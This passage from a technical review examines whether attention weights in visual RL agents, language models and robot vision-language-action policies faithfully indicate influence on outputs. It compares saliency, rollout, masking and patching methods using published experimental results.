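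| Gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | All weights | None | Pixel | Yes |
| Relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward pass | All weights and activations | Zero, implicitly | Pixel | Yes |
| Local blur | 257 forward passes | Outputs | Blurred frame | Every fifth pixel | No |
| Object removal | k + 1 forward passes | Outputs and object templates | Background colour | Object | Yes |
| SARFA | As for the alteration used | Q-values | Any | Any | Yes |
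| Sampled Shapley values | Thousands of forward passes | Outputs | Any | Usually regions | Yes |
| SSINet | 1 pass, after training | All weights | Black | Pixel | No |
| VisionMask | 1 pass, after training | Gradients through the policy | Chosen constant | Pixel | Yes |

Attention takes the least compute of these methods once an agent is trained, but it is the only one that requires training a new agent if the existing one has no attention layer. Its weights are part of the agent's own computation, so reading them requires no artificial images. However, the agent usually uses the same weights for every action, so a single map can't show why it went left instead of right. Saliency methods can show this if they score one action at a time.

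It is harder to establish whether attention or saliency is more faithful. A direct test would rank the same agent's image regions by each method and run the same insertion and deletion tests on both rankings, which no published comparison fully does. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) overlays attention maps and blur maps of the same agents to see whether they overlap, much as Mott and colleagues had done. Nikulin and colleagues made a quantitative comparison, but they measured agreement with human gaze.

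*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores agents' saliency maps by how well they match the task-relevant parts of the image. Its agent scored 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.86 for SGQN and 0.83 for SVEA. This score, like agreement with human gaze, does not measure faithfulness.

Recent work on other kinds of model comes closer to comparing attention with saliency. *CAMAL* (2026) applies removal and insertion tests to a model's own attention, and reports an area under the insertion curve 35.3 per cent higher than that of an earlier method of training attention. This result only compares two attention models. *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies the same insertion and deletion tests to raw attention, Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and its own method, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. Its own method did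 as well as the others or better. These tests used a vision-language model that responds to still images, so the ranking may not carry over to an agent whose actions affect the next frame it sees.

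## Whether attention weights measure influence

Because no one has put an agent's attention map through the full insertion and deletion tests, the case for treating weights as influence rests largely on reasoning about how attention works. Mott and colleagues, for example, write that attention built into the agent gives more assurance than other saliency methods that the highlighted regions cause its actions. Getting from "this region has a high weight" to "the action depends on this region" takes four premises:

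1. All visual information passes through the attention layer, and each vector there describes its own region.
2. The value vectors are of comparable size.
3. No other set of weights would give the same output.
4. Altering a region changes the output through that region's value, and not by shifting the weights of other regions.

Researchers first tested these premises on language models, where the inputs are words instead of image regions.

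### Vectors that describe more than their own word

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, count attention weights as an explanation only if they show why the network made its prediction. Their networks classify texts, answer questions about them or predict whether one sentence follows from another. An LSTM processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word, an attention layer averages the vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction.

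If the weights explain the prediction, they should rank the words roughly by influence. Jain and Wallace measured influence by the gradient and by leaving out one word at a time. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For film reviews, the weights had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with the leave-one-out measure. A τ of 0.37 means that the weights and the gradient put about 69 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For posts about hockey and baseball, τ with the gradient was only about 0.1.

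Jain and Wallace then replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately. The correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to about 0.65 for both the reviews and the posts. They suspect the LSTM had lowered the correlation, because each of its vectors can contain information from every word in the text. They also note that neither measure of influence is a gold standard, and that irrelevant words may add noise to τ. But noise alone would not explain why the correlation was so much higher with the simpler encoder.

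In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) found the same pattern with a different test. They hold that an explanation must reflect the network's true reasons, but they tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They erased vectors by setting their weights to zero, then rescaled the remaining weights and recomputed the prediction. In networks that split a text into sentences and weight each one, erasing the highest-weighted sentence rarely changed the predicted class. In each of the four datasets, more than 84 per cent of texts kept their class both after this erasure and after a random sentence was erased instead.

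They also erased inputs in order of attention weight, highest first, until the predicted class changed. With a recurrent encoder, they often had to erase a large share of the words. They had to erase far fewer when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours, and fewer still without an encoder. In that last case, the weights generally ranked words at least as well as gradients did.

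A bottleneck alone therefore doesn't satisfy the first premise. Mott and colleagues' agent has one, but its convolutional layers and recurrent vision core spread information between cells before attention is applied, much as the LSTM spreads it between words. Agents with add-on attention modules lack even the bottleneck, because their later layers still receive the whole grid.

### Large weights on small vectors

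The three-patch example showed that a patch with 70 per cent of the weight can contribute nothing if its value is zero. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, looked for this in BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They replaced the weight with the length of the vector that each input adds to the sum:

$$\lVert \alpha_i f(x_i)\rVert ,\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O .$$

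Here x is the input vector, W^V and b^V are the parameters that compute its value vector, and f(x) is that value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix W^O.

BERT puts a marker between two passages of text and often gives it a very large weight. Across 992 passages from Wikipedia, the weight and the length of f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69 for the markers, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. The markers' large weights mostly fell on short vectors, so the markers added little to the output. This explains an earlier finding that changing these weights hardly affects BERT's predictions.

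The usual interpretation is that a head puts its weight on the marker when it has no useful information to collect, because softmax weights must sum to one. A visual agent could do the same with a patch of wall or a status panel, and the brightest spot on its attention map would then mean that the head had no useful information to collect.

Serrano and Smith's results also count against the second premise. One of their rankings used the gradient of the prediction with respect to each weight. In a weighted sum, this gradient measures how strongly an input's value vector pushes the prediction, leaving out the size of the weight. They compared how many texts each ranking needed fewer erasures in to change the predicted class. In every network with an encoder, the count for the gradient ranking was at least 1.6 times the count for the attention ranking. Multiplying the gradient by the weight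 often did slightly better still.

Multiplying weights by vector lengths is an improvement, and in the three-patch example it ranks the patches in the same order as zeroing the values does. But it ignores direction. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally long, yet if the later layers use only the first entry, the second vector has no influence, whatever its weight. The gradient accounts for direction but requires a separate calculation for each action.

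### Different weights with the same output

Jain and Wallace also expected different weights to lead to different predictions. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times, and the prediction often barely moved, even when one word had a very high weight. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but the network gave the review the same probability of being negative. The records of patients with diabetes were an exception. They probably contain a few decisive words, and moving the weight off these changed the prediction.

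Simple arithmetic shows that such alternatives are likely. In the three-patch example, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give the same output, −0.2, as the original 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. In Mott and colleagues' agent, each answer is a weighted average of 540 cells and contains 184 numbers. Keeping those numbers and the total weight fixed imposes 185 conditions on the 540 weights, which leaves at least 355 independent ways to shift the weights without changing the answer.

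Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace searched for new attention weights separately for each text, whereas a network computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, which limits the weights it can produce. The objection also applies to the agent of Mott and colleagues. Its queries have only 72 numbers, so it cannot produce most of those alternative maps.

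Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole networks to match the original network's predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible from the original's. They also tested the attention weights from each network by using them in a simple network that processes each word separately. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The distance between two sets of attention weights is at most 0.69.

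| Task | Original | Equal weights | Trained to differ | Distance from original weights | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, differing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.690 | 0.65 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.938 | 0.58 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.815 | 0.62 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.62 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

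For short film reviews, equal weights did almost as well as learned ones, so changing the weights could not have had much effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can't explain a prediction that the network can make without it. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points and found that, for patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a good deal between networks.

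On long film reviews, the network trained to produce different attention weights was as accurate as the original, although its weights differed from the original's almost as much as possible. The simple network was much less accurate with those weights than with the original ones. The LSTM's mixing of information between words would account for both results. If every word's vector contains the sentiment of the whole review, the LSTM network can put its weight on almost any word and still classify the review correctly. The simple network doesn't mix words this way, so its accuracy depends on the sentiment of the particular words it weights.

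The two pairs of researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects what the network did. They argue that a plausible explanation can be one of several, since "existence does not entail exclusivity". They accept Jain and Wallace's correlation results and agree that alternative weights are a problem for anyone seeking a single faithful explanation. Their simple network shows that the original weights pick out words useful for the task, but it doesn't show that the original network depended on those words.

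The third premise matters less for measuring influence than the amount of discussion about it suggests. In the three-patch example, the third patch determines the action even though other weights would give the same output. If weight can move from one region to another without any effect, the two regions provide much the same information to the later layers. This counts against claims that an agent acted because it attended to one of those regions in particular.

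### Weights that shift when the image changes

Altering a region usually changes its key, and with it every weight in the softmax. Suppose a small alteration changes region i's value by δv and its score by δs, while the query stays the same. Differentiating the attention formula gives the change in the output a:

$$\delta a=\alpha_i\bigl[\delta v_i+(v_i-a)\,\delta s_i\bigr].$$

The first term is the effect of the change in the region's value, and the second is the effect of the shift in weights. The second term is large when the region's value is far from the current average. Both terms are multiplied by the region's weight, so a slight change in a region with almost no weight has almost no effect on the output. This partly supports inferring influence from weight.

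A low attention weight in one frame doesn't show that the agent would ignore something new in that place, because a large change in a patch's score can sharply raise its weight. If an empty patch has a weight of 0.001 and its score rises by 8 when a fireball enters it, its weight jumps to about 0.75, leaving about a quarter of the total for all the other patches together.

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients, but let them change when they left out words. Both methods gave similarly weak correlations with the attention weights, so changes in the weights were probably not the main reason the correlations were weak in their networks. Such changes may matter more in a game, where an object can appear in a patch that was empty one frame earlier.

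The effect of altering a region also depends on where the query comes from. In Mott and colleagues' agent, altering the current frame changes the keys and values but does not change the query until the next frame. In self-attention, altering a region also changes the query computed from that region.

### Altered games and planted features

Annasamy and Sycara (2018), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, built an agent whose attention weights fully determine its Q-values. The network turns the frames into 256 numbers and compares them with 20 stored keys for each action. Each key has a fixed return between −25 and 25, and the Q-value is the average of these returns, weighted by attention. Because the weights apply to returns, they show how much reward the agent expects but not which part of the image led to that expectation.

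Annasamy and Sycara used a decoder to turn the keys back into pictures. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pictures for each action contained yellow blobs in many places, which suggested that the agent had memorised positions of the player. They tested this by adding a pellet next to a path the agent had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and repeated its old moves, with its attention weights still concentrated on a few returns. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangle of enemy ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them.

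These are a few hand-made cases, but they show that concentrated attention does not mean an agent has understood the scene. The evidence for memorised positions is weaker. When Annasamy and Sycara chose actions by comparing the current frame with the decoded pictures, their choices matched the agent's at most 31 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. The pictures therefore capture only part of the policy.

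Bramlage and Cortese (2021), in *Generalized attention-weighted reinforcement learning*, gave their agent some input features that they knew were irrelevant. Instead of pixels, the agent receives quantities such as the positions of the ball and the paddles. There are eight of these in Pong and 41 in Asteroids, each given for the last four time steps. Bramlage and Cortese added the same quantities from one or three other games, which a separate trained agent was playing in parallel. The added features look just like the real ones but are unrelated to the agent's own game.

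With these distractors, the self-attention agent learned best overall, although a much deeper convolutional network came close in the harder games. Bramlage and Cortese report that the attention maps distinguish the real features from the copies, but the main text gives no error rate. The result supports using attention to separate useful inputs from useless ones. It doesn't show that the weights rank the useful inputs correctly, and the agent didn't have to find objects in an image. Greydanus and colleagues had earlier planted a cue in pixels to test blur maps. One could test attention similarly by placing a second game beside the first on the screen, changing each game in turn, and comparing each change's effect on the agent's action with the attention weights.

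Another of their experiments distinguishes weight from influence more clearly. One version of the agent computed its weights only from each feature's place in the list, so the weights were the same in every frame, yet it scored nearly as well as the full agent. The ball's position presumably matters more when the ball is about to reach the paddle, but this agent always gives it the same weight. Another version computed the weights only from the features' contents, and in Pong it attended to the ball mainly when it was near the paddles. This version played much worse, although its attention maps look more informative.

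### Tests on robot policies in 2026

In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked attention links in two vision-language-action models, which control a robot based on camera images and a written instruction, and ran each on simulated tasks. With all links open, one of the models, π0.5, succeeded in 93.5 per cent of attempts on one set of ten tasks. It never succeeded when the part that generates the actions could no longer attend to the image. Blocking only the links to the instruction words lowered its success rate by an average of 1.3 percentage points, so cutting links does not by itself explain the failure.

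The other model, OpenVLA, still succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts on a set of spatial tasks without direct attention to the image, down from 75.5 per cent with it. The vectors for the written prompt already contained information from the image, which the model could use to choose its action. A map of direct attention to the image would not show this route.

*Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested whether changing a policy's attention weights also changes its behaviour. The researchers trained some copies of π0.5 with cameras that sometimes went black, which made them more robust to camera failures. They then took a policy without this training and added a constant g to the attention scores for each camera and for the robot's own state, which multiplies the weights by e^g before the softmax rescales them. They chose the constants so that each source got the same share of attention, relative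 to the others, as in the robust policies. This did not make the policy as robust. The researchers point out that they matched only the total for each source, so how the weights are distributed within each source may still matter.

A model's computation can also change while its attention weights stay much the same. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that steers a robot by modifying the hidden vectors inside its policy. The attention maps looked similar with and without the modification, and the share of attention on the object the robot was handling hardly changed. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that when a language model was told not to use a certain word, its attention to that word was nearly the same whether it obeyed (0.012) or not (0.011).

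On average, a higher attention weight does tend to go with more influence on the output. Serrano and Smith found that erasing the highest weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and Jain and Wallace's average correlations, though often weak, were all positive. But exceptions are common, and readers can't tell from the attention map alone which frames they are.

Some researchers measure influence directly instead of using attention weights. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) applies 100 random blur masks to each camera image, on a 7-by-7 grid, and scores each region by how much the robot's action changes when that region is blurred.

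### Designs that make the premises true

The first premise holds for the current frame if the agent cuts the image into separate patches, encodes each one on its own, and sends only the weighted sum of the encodings to the policy. Any recurrent layer must come after the attention. Even then, the agent's memory holds information from earlier frames, which the current map can't show. Pham and Cangelosi's non-overlapping filters provide the separate patches, but their agent passes on the whole grid instead of a weighted sum.

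Scaling all value vectors to the same length would satisfy the second premise. The agent could then no longer give an unimportant patch a short vector, so it would need somewhere else to put unused weight, such as an extra input that is always zero. The vectors could still point in directions that have no effect on later layers. For an existing agent, one can instead multiply each weight by the length of its value vector or, better, by the gradient for the action in question.

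The third premise, that only one set of weights gives a particular result, can hold for the weighted sum but is unlikely to hold for the action. Sorokin and colleagues' agent averages 49 vectors of 256 numbers each, and normally only one set of weights gives a particular average. But an Atari agent has at most 18 actions, and so at most 18 Q-values, which many different averages can produce. Keeping only a few regions reduces the number of alternative sets of weights. Training several agents with different random seeds, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with their models, at least shows how much the attention maps vary between agents that perform equally well.

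The fourth premise requires that the weights not compete. If each region's weight is a sigmoid or SoftPlus function of that region alone, altering the region changes only its own weight. The coarse SoftPlus module of Nikulin and colleagues works roughly this way, except that its receptive fields overlap, and it lowered the agent's score little or not at all. But it fails the first premise because it passes the whole grid to the later layers. None of the agents described so far meets all four premises.

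## Attention across many layers in transformer policies

In a transformer policy, each attention layer after the first attends to vectors that the previous layer has already mixed. Zambaldi, Raposo and colleagues (2018), in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a small agent of this kind and trained it entirely by reinforcement learning. Two convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of feature vectors, and the agent appends each cell's coordinates. One or more attention blocks follow. In each block, the agent computes a weighted average of all cells' value vectors for every cell, passes it through a small network and adds the result to the cell's existing vector, which is called a residual connection. Finally, the agent takes each feature's maximum over the grid and computes the action probabilities and the value estimate from these maxima.

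The test environment, Box-World, is a 12-by-12-pixel room with coloured keys and locked boxes. Each key opens a lock of the same colour and works only once, and opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable. The agent with attention solved more than 98 per cent of levels, while a convolutional agent without it solved fewer than 75 per cent. One attention block was enough when the wrong branches were one box long, but branches of three boxes required more blocks.

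In one attention head, each key attended mostly to the locks it could open, and in another, each key attended to the agent's own position. The first pattern could have been simple colour matching, so the researchers repeated the analysis with an arbitrary coding of keys and locks, and found the same pattern. The agent also solved 97 per cent of levels that required key and lock pairs it had never needed in training, against 13 per cent for the convolutional agent. This result is stronger evidence than the attention maps that the agent had learned a general rule about keys. The maps show which locks a key's vector collects information from, but not how the agent chooses between them. A key's vector affects the action only through the features for which it has the highest value on the whole grid.

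The attention agent also played seven short scenarios from the strategy game StarCraft II and outscored a grandmaster in four. The convolutional agent beat the grandmaster in two of those four, so attention explains only part of this result. The convolutional agent's scores were usually close to the attention agent's, such as 295 against 303 in one scenario, but in another it scored 602 against 736.

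### Following weights through the layers

If a patch of wall has attended to the ball in the first layer, a large weight on that patch in the second layer may reflect information about the ball. Residual connections are a second problem, since they carry information forward without any attention weight. Averaging across heads is a third. An average of Zambaldi and colleagues' two heads would mix locks with the agent's position and match neither head.

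Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, combines the layers into one map. It averages the heads of each layer l into a matrix A_l, whose row i holds the weights that token i gives to all tokens. It then mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the layers together:

$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12 A_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1 .$$

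This is the path counting that Horsch and colleagues used for sparse links, except that each link has a weight instead of a value of one. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes each entry of R as a sum over paths, where each path contributes the product of its weights.

Take two layers and three tokens: a patch with the ball, a patch of wall and a readout token from which the policy computes its action. In the first layer, the ball and the wall both give weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the ball, the wall and the readout. The readout gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. In the second layer, the readout gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so a map of the last layer shows seven times as much weight on the wall as on the ball. Mixing in the identity matrix gives

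$$\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.05&0.05\\0.40&0.55&0.05\\0.20&0.10&0.70\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{last row of }\hat A_2=(0.05,\;0.35,\;0.60).$$

| Route to the readout | From the ball | From the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Through the ball's vector | 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 |
| Through the wall's vector | 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.140 | 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.1925 |
| Through the readout's own vector | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.120 | 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.060 |
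| Total | 0.305 | 0.255 |

Rollout therefore gives the ball a higher score than the wall. Most of the ball's score comes from the wall's vector and from the information already in the readout after the first layer.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input to the readout. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, which gives 0.6 for the ball and 0.5 for the wall. The amount of computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

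They tested both methods on a six-layer language model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and measured the effect on the prediction. The last layer's raw attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The first layer's raw weights did nearly as well, at 0.69, probably because information from different tokens had not yet mixed. On a larger pretrained model that classifies film reviews, all the methods correlated only weakly with input gradients, at 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

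Rollout corrects for mixing but keeps the other weaknesses of attention weights. It ignores the length and direction of the value vectors, and its scores are never negative, so two contributions that cancel out in the network still add up in the scores. Rollout also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual connection. If a layer's attention output is much shorter than the vector it is added to, the true share of attention is far below one half.

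*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) brings in the output that the map is supposed to explain. For every head, it multiplies the relevance R of each attention weight, computed by relevance propagation, by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that weight. It sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and multiplies the layers as rollout does:

$$\bar A_l=I+\text{mean}_h\bigl[\max(0,\;\nabla A_{l,h}\odot R_{l,h})\bigr].$$

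Applied to a policy, this method could produce separate maps for "left" and "right", which rollout cannot. But because it discards the negative products, a patch that counts against the chosen action may not appear on the map, even if removing that patch would make the agent more confident.

### Background patches that attract attention

Many robot policies get their image features from a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them with attention layers. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) shows that some patches, mostly of plain background, have vectors of unusually large magnitude. The network appears to reuse these vectors as storage for its own computations. The patches show up in attention maps as bright spots on an empty wall or sky.

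Their remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. The network learns to store the information there, and the attention maps become smoother. The original method trains the network with registers from the start, but later methods work on networks that are already trained. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, train a copy with registers, using the frozen original as its teacher. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) finds the neurons that create the long vectors and edits their activations without retraining.

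The number of affected patches depends on how outliers are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the longest 2 per cent of vectors in each network as outliers. This makes networks easy to compare, but it would label some vectors as outliers even in a network where none is unusually long.

A background patch that is bright in the attention map may thus contribute little, like the markers in BERT, or it may contribute a lot by storing information from the rest of the image. In the second case, painting over the patch might hardly change the action, since the network could store the same information in another patch. Registers remove the misleading spot from the attention map, but they do not show which patches supplied the information they hold.

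### Blocking attention in robot policies

Most of the recent evidence on attention in policies comes from vision-language-action models, and mostly concerns policies trained by imitation. π0.5, OpenVLA, its variant OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 all learned robot control by copying recorded demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. They start from models pretrained on images and text, and their training doesn't require them to estimate the return.

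In VLA-Trace, Shi and colleagues blocked a link by adding minus infinity to its score before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. The results described earlier, from the LIBERO benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, concerned the stage when the model generates an action. The researchers also intervened in the preceding stage, when the model combines the images and the instruction.

When Shi and colleagues stopped π0.5's image and instruction tokens from attending to each other in that first stage, success on the long tasks fell from 93.5 per cent to zero. Success rose to 71.5 per cent when they also stopped the action tokens from attending to any text, so the robot could often complete these tasks without the exchange between image and instruction tokens. It probably failed under the first restriction because it still used text tokens whose vectors were now unlike any from training.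 This explanation doesn't cover every case, because adding the second restriction lowered success further in the other three sets of tasks. Shi and colleagues interpret their results as showing what a model needs under a particular intervention, and they caution against equating these failures with natural ones.

Blocking π0.5's action tokens from attending to a start marker and a line break, which have no content of their own, cut success on the long tasks to 57.5 per cent. Blocking attention to the words of the instruction cut it only to 86.0 per cent. The marker and the line break may take up unused attention weight, or they may act like registers and hold information from the image and the instruction. The blocking experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

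Shi and colleagues also looked for the layers that matter most. Blocking attention in a single layer can miss a dependence, because the residual connection carries information past the blocked layer, so they also blocked groups of three, five or seven neighbouring layers. In π0.5, blocking attention to the image in just the group of layers around the most vulnerable one reduced success on the long tasks to 4 per cent. OpenVLA had several vulnerable regions spread over more of the network.

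They then compared attention with the effect of hiding parts of the image. OpenVLA's brightest patch lay on the robot or a relevant object in 96 per cent of frames, and π0.5's in only 63 per cent. Yet painting over the target objects in the background colour reduced π0.5's average success more, from 87 to 10 per cent, compared with a fall from 70 to 22 per cent for OpenVLA. Painting over the robot reduced OpenVLA's success to almost zero. The position of the brightest patch was therefore a poor indicator of which model depended more on seeing the object.

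The replacement colour mattered here too. π0.5 succeeded in 34 per cent of attempts with the gripper painted in the background colour and 80 per cent with it painted black, presumably because the black shape still showed where the gripper was. Surprisingly, in the set of tasks about picking out objects, X-VLA still succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts with the target painted over, compared with 99 per cent when it was left visible. It may have learned where the objects usually lie.

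### Masking regions and measuring the action

Another way around the layers is to treat the whole network as a closed box and alter only its input. The random blur masks of *Embodied Interpretability* do this, and the paper calls the result the Interventional Significance Score:

$$S=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl\lVert\pi(\tilde s_k)-\pi(s)\bigr\rVert^2\,(1-m_k).$$

Here m_k is a mask that equals one where the image stays visible, p is the probability of staying visible, and s̃_k is the partly blurred image. A region's score is the average change in the action over the masks that hide it.

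These masks also hide other regions, which inflates the scores. Suppose an image has two regions, only the first affects the action, and hiding it changes the action by a squared distance of 1. If each region has a 70 per cent chance of being hidden, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.7 despite having no influence. The ranking is still correct, and the paper recommends the uncorrected score only for ranking. The paper describes its setting of 0.3 sometimes as the probability that a region stays visible and sometimes as the share masked. If 0.3 is the share masked, the second region would score 0.3.

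The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 demonstrations and tested the score by altering irrelevant parts of the image. The correlation between the size of the change in a map and the size of the change in the action was 0.64 to 0.78 for their score, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention, and 0.33 to 0.47 for the length of each patch's vector. The test favours their score because that score is computed from changes in the action. The attention maps came from the last layer of the image encoder, before the model combines the image with the instruction, so the result doesn't apply to attention from the action tokens to the image.

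Across 41 tasks, the robot succeeded less often on tasks where irrelevant background made up more of the highest-scoring tenth of the image (correlation −0.77). Familiarity could explain part of this, because the robot had trained on 18 of the tasks and succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts at those, compared with 24 per cent at the rest. Computing one set of scores takes 5.2 seconds, about 66 times as long as computing an action, which is too slow to use while the robot is moving.

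Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, applied the score to four models that follow written directions through buildings and compared it with two other methods. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at small steps between a corrupted input and the original, then multiplies the average by the total change in the input. The Token Activation Map measures how strongly each image token's vector points towards the word the model has just produced, after removing what earlier words explain. The study compares finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot link their maps to imitation or reinforcement learning.

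The researchers marked by hand the parts of the image that should matter for each of 200 decisions. The table gives the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fell inside these areas.

| Model | Masking score, top 1% | Masking score, top 50% | Integrated gradients, top 1% | Integrated gradients, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
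| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The masking score's brightest pixels agreed better with the annotations in all four models, though only slightly in NaVILA. For DualVLN, integrated gradients did about equally well with the top 1 per cent of pixels and the top half, so its brightest pixels were hardly more informative than the others. The researchers judged the Token Activation Map by eye. It located objects such as stairs and doors well, but gave diffuse maps for "move forward", which doesn't refer to an object in the picture.

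Agreement with annotations, like agreement with human gaze, does not show that an attention map is faithful to what the model uses. The maps also cover only part of what the models use. Makowski and colleagues found that blurring remembered images affected CorrectNav and DualVLN more as the route went on.

### When gradients stand in for interventions

Researchers can also intervene inside the network. Activation patching runs a model on a normal and a corrupted input, then repeats the corrupted run with one layer's activation a copied from the normal run. The change in the output shows whether that activation carries information that matters. Each layer or token needs its own run, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect M from a gradient:

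$$\Delta M\approx(a_{\text{normal}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\nabla_a M .$$

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compared the estimate with the true effect in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The images were left unchanged and the instructions were corrupted, for example by swapping "left" and "right". M was the error in predicting the demonstrated movement. The correlation between the estimated and true effects was 0.946 in GR00T and 0.089 in π0.5, the latter indistinguishable from chance. For swapped directions, the estimates in four of π0.5's layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while the true effects were clearly negative.

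Such an estimate can fail even for attention itself. When the fireball in the earlier example enters an empty patch, the patch's attention score rises by 8 and its weight rises from 0.001 to about 0.75. The gradient at the starting point is about 0.001, so the estimated rise in weight is only about 0.008. Wulff and Cangelosi likewise suspect a threshold or saturation effect in π0.5. Gradient-weighted attention maps use the same kind of approximation, so anyone who makes one for a new policy should check at least a sample of it against real alterations.

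### Dropping image tokens to save computation

In transformer policies with many layers, feature selection mostly means pruning. The model processes the image for a few layers, ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive, and drops the lowest-ranked ones. Three camera images of 16 by 16 patches each make 768 tokens, and self-attention between them takes 589,824 comparisons per head in every layer. Keeping a quarter of the tokens reduces this to 36,864, or one sixteenth, in the layers after pruning, while the earlier layers still make all 589,824 comparisons.

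Pruning can also remove distractions. *Embodied Interpretability* describes a 2026 framework, Distracting Token Pruning, that uses attention maps to find and drop image tokens that interfere with a robot's decisions. *Embodied Interpretability* argues, however, that attention maps do not establish which regions the action depends on.

Low attention weight is a risky criterion for pruning patches. Background patches that the network uses for storage may rank high and displace useful ones, and a patch with a low weight in one layer may matter in a later one. Pruning a patch partway through the network also doesn't fully remove it from the policy's input, so a robot that still succeeds may be using information from the pruned patches.

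The masking experiments in VLA-Trace give a rough idea of how much removing the background could lower success rates. They changed the image and did not prune any tokens. The table gives success rates, in per cent, averaged over the four sets of LIBERO tasks.

| Model | Original image | Background as a coarse mosaic | Background black |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 86.6 | 78.9 | 61.4 |
| OpenVLA | 69.5 | 66.7 | 39.5 |
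| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2 | 91.4 | 69.2 |

The models could work without most of the background detail, but removing the background entirely lowered their performance by 25 to 30 percentage points. Part of that drop may come from the unfamiliar black areas, which pruning would not create. Still, the results suggest that discarding everything outside the robot and the objects may be unsafe. A coarser representation of the background might save computation with a smaller drop in performance than removing it.

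### Training the attention itself

Reinforcement learning normally changes attention only indirectly, through attention's effect on the output. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a training signal that acts directly on attention in two versions of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. Both versions had learned from text and images before the reinforcement learning began, and neither controls robots.

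For each question, the model produces eight answers. The method, GRAD, takes the answer with the highest reward and uses its attention over the image as a target for the worse answers:

$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\max(-A_i,0)\;D_{\text{JS}}\bigl(p_i\,\Vert\,p_{\text{best}}\bigr).$$

A_i is positive if answer i earned more reward than its group's average and negative if it earned less, so only the n below-average answers contribute. D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far an answer's attention p_i is from that of the best answer. An earlier method, OPAD, pushed the model away from the attention of failed answers. Yang and colleagues object that an answer can fail because of bad reasoning even when the model attended to the right place.

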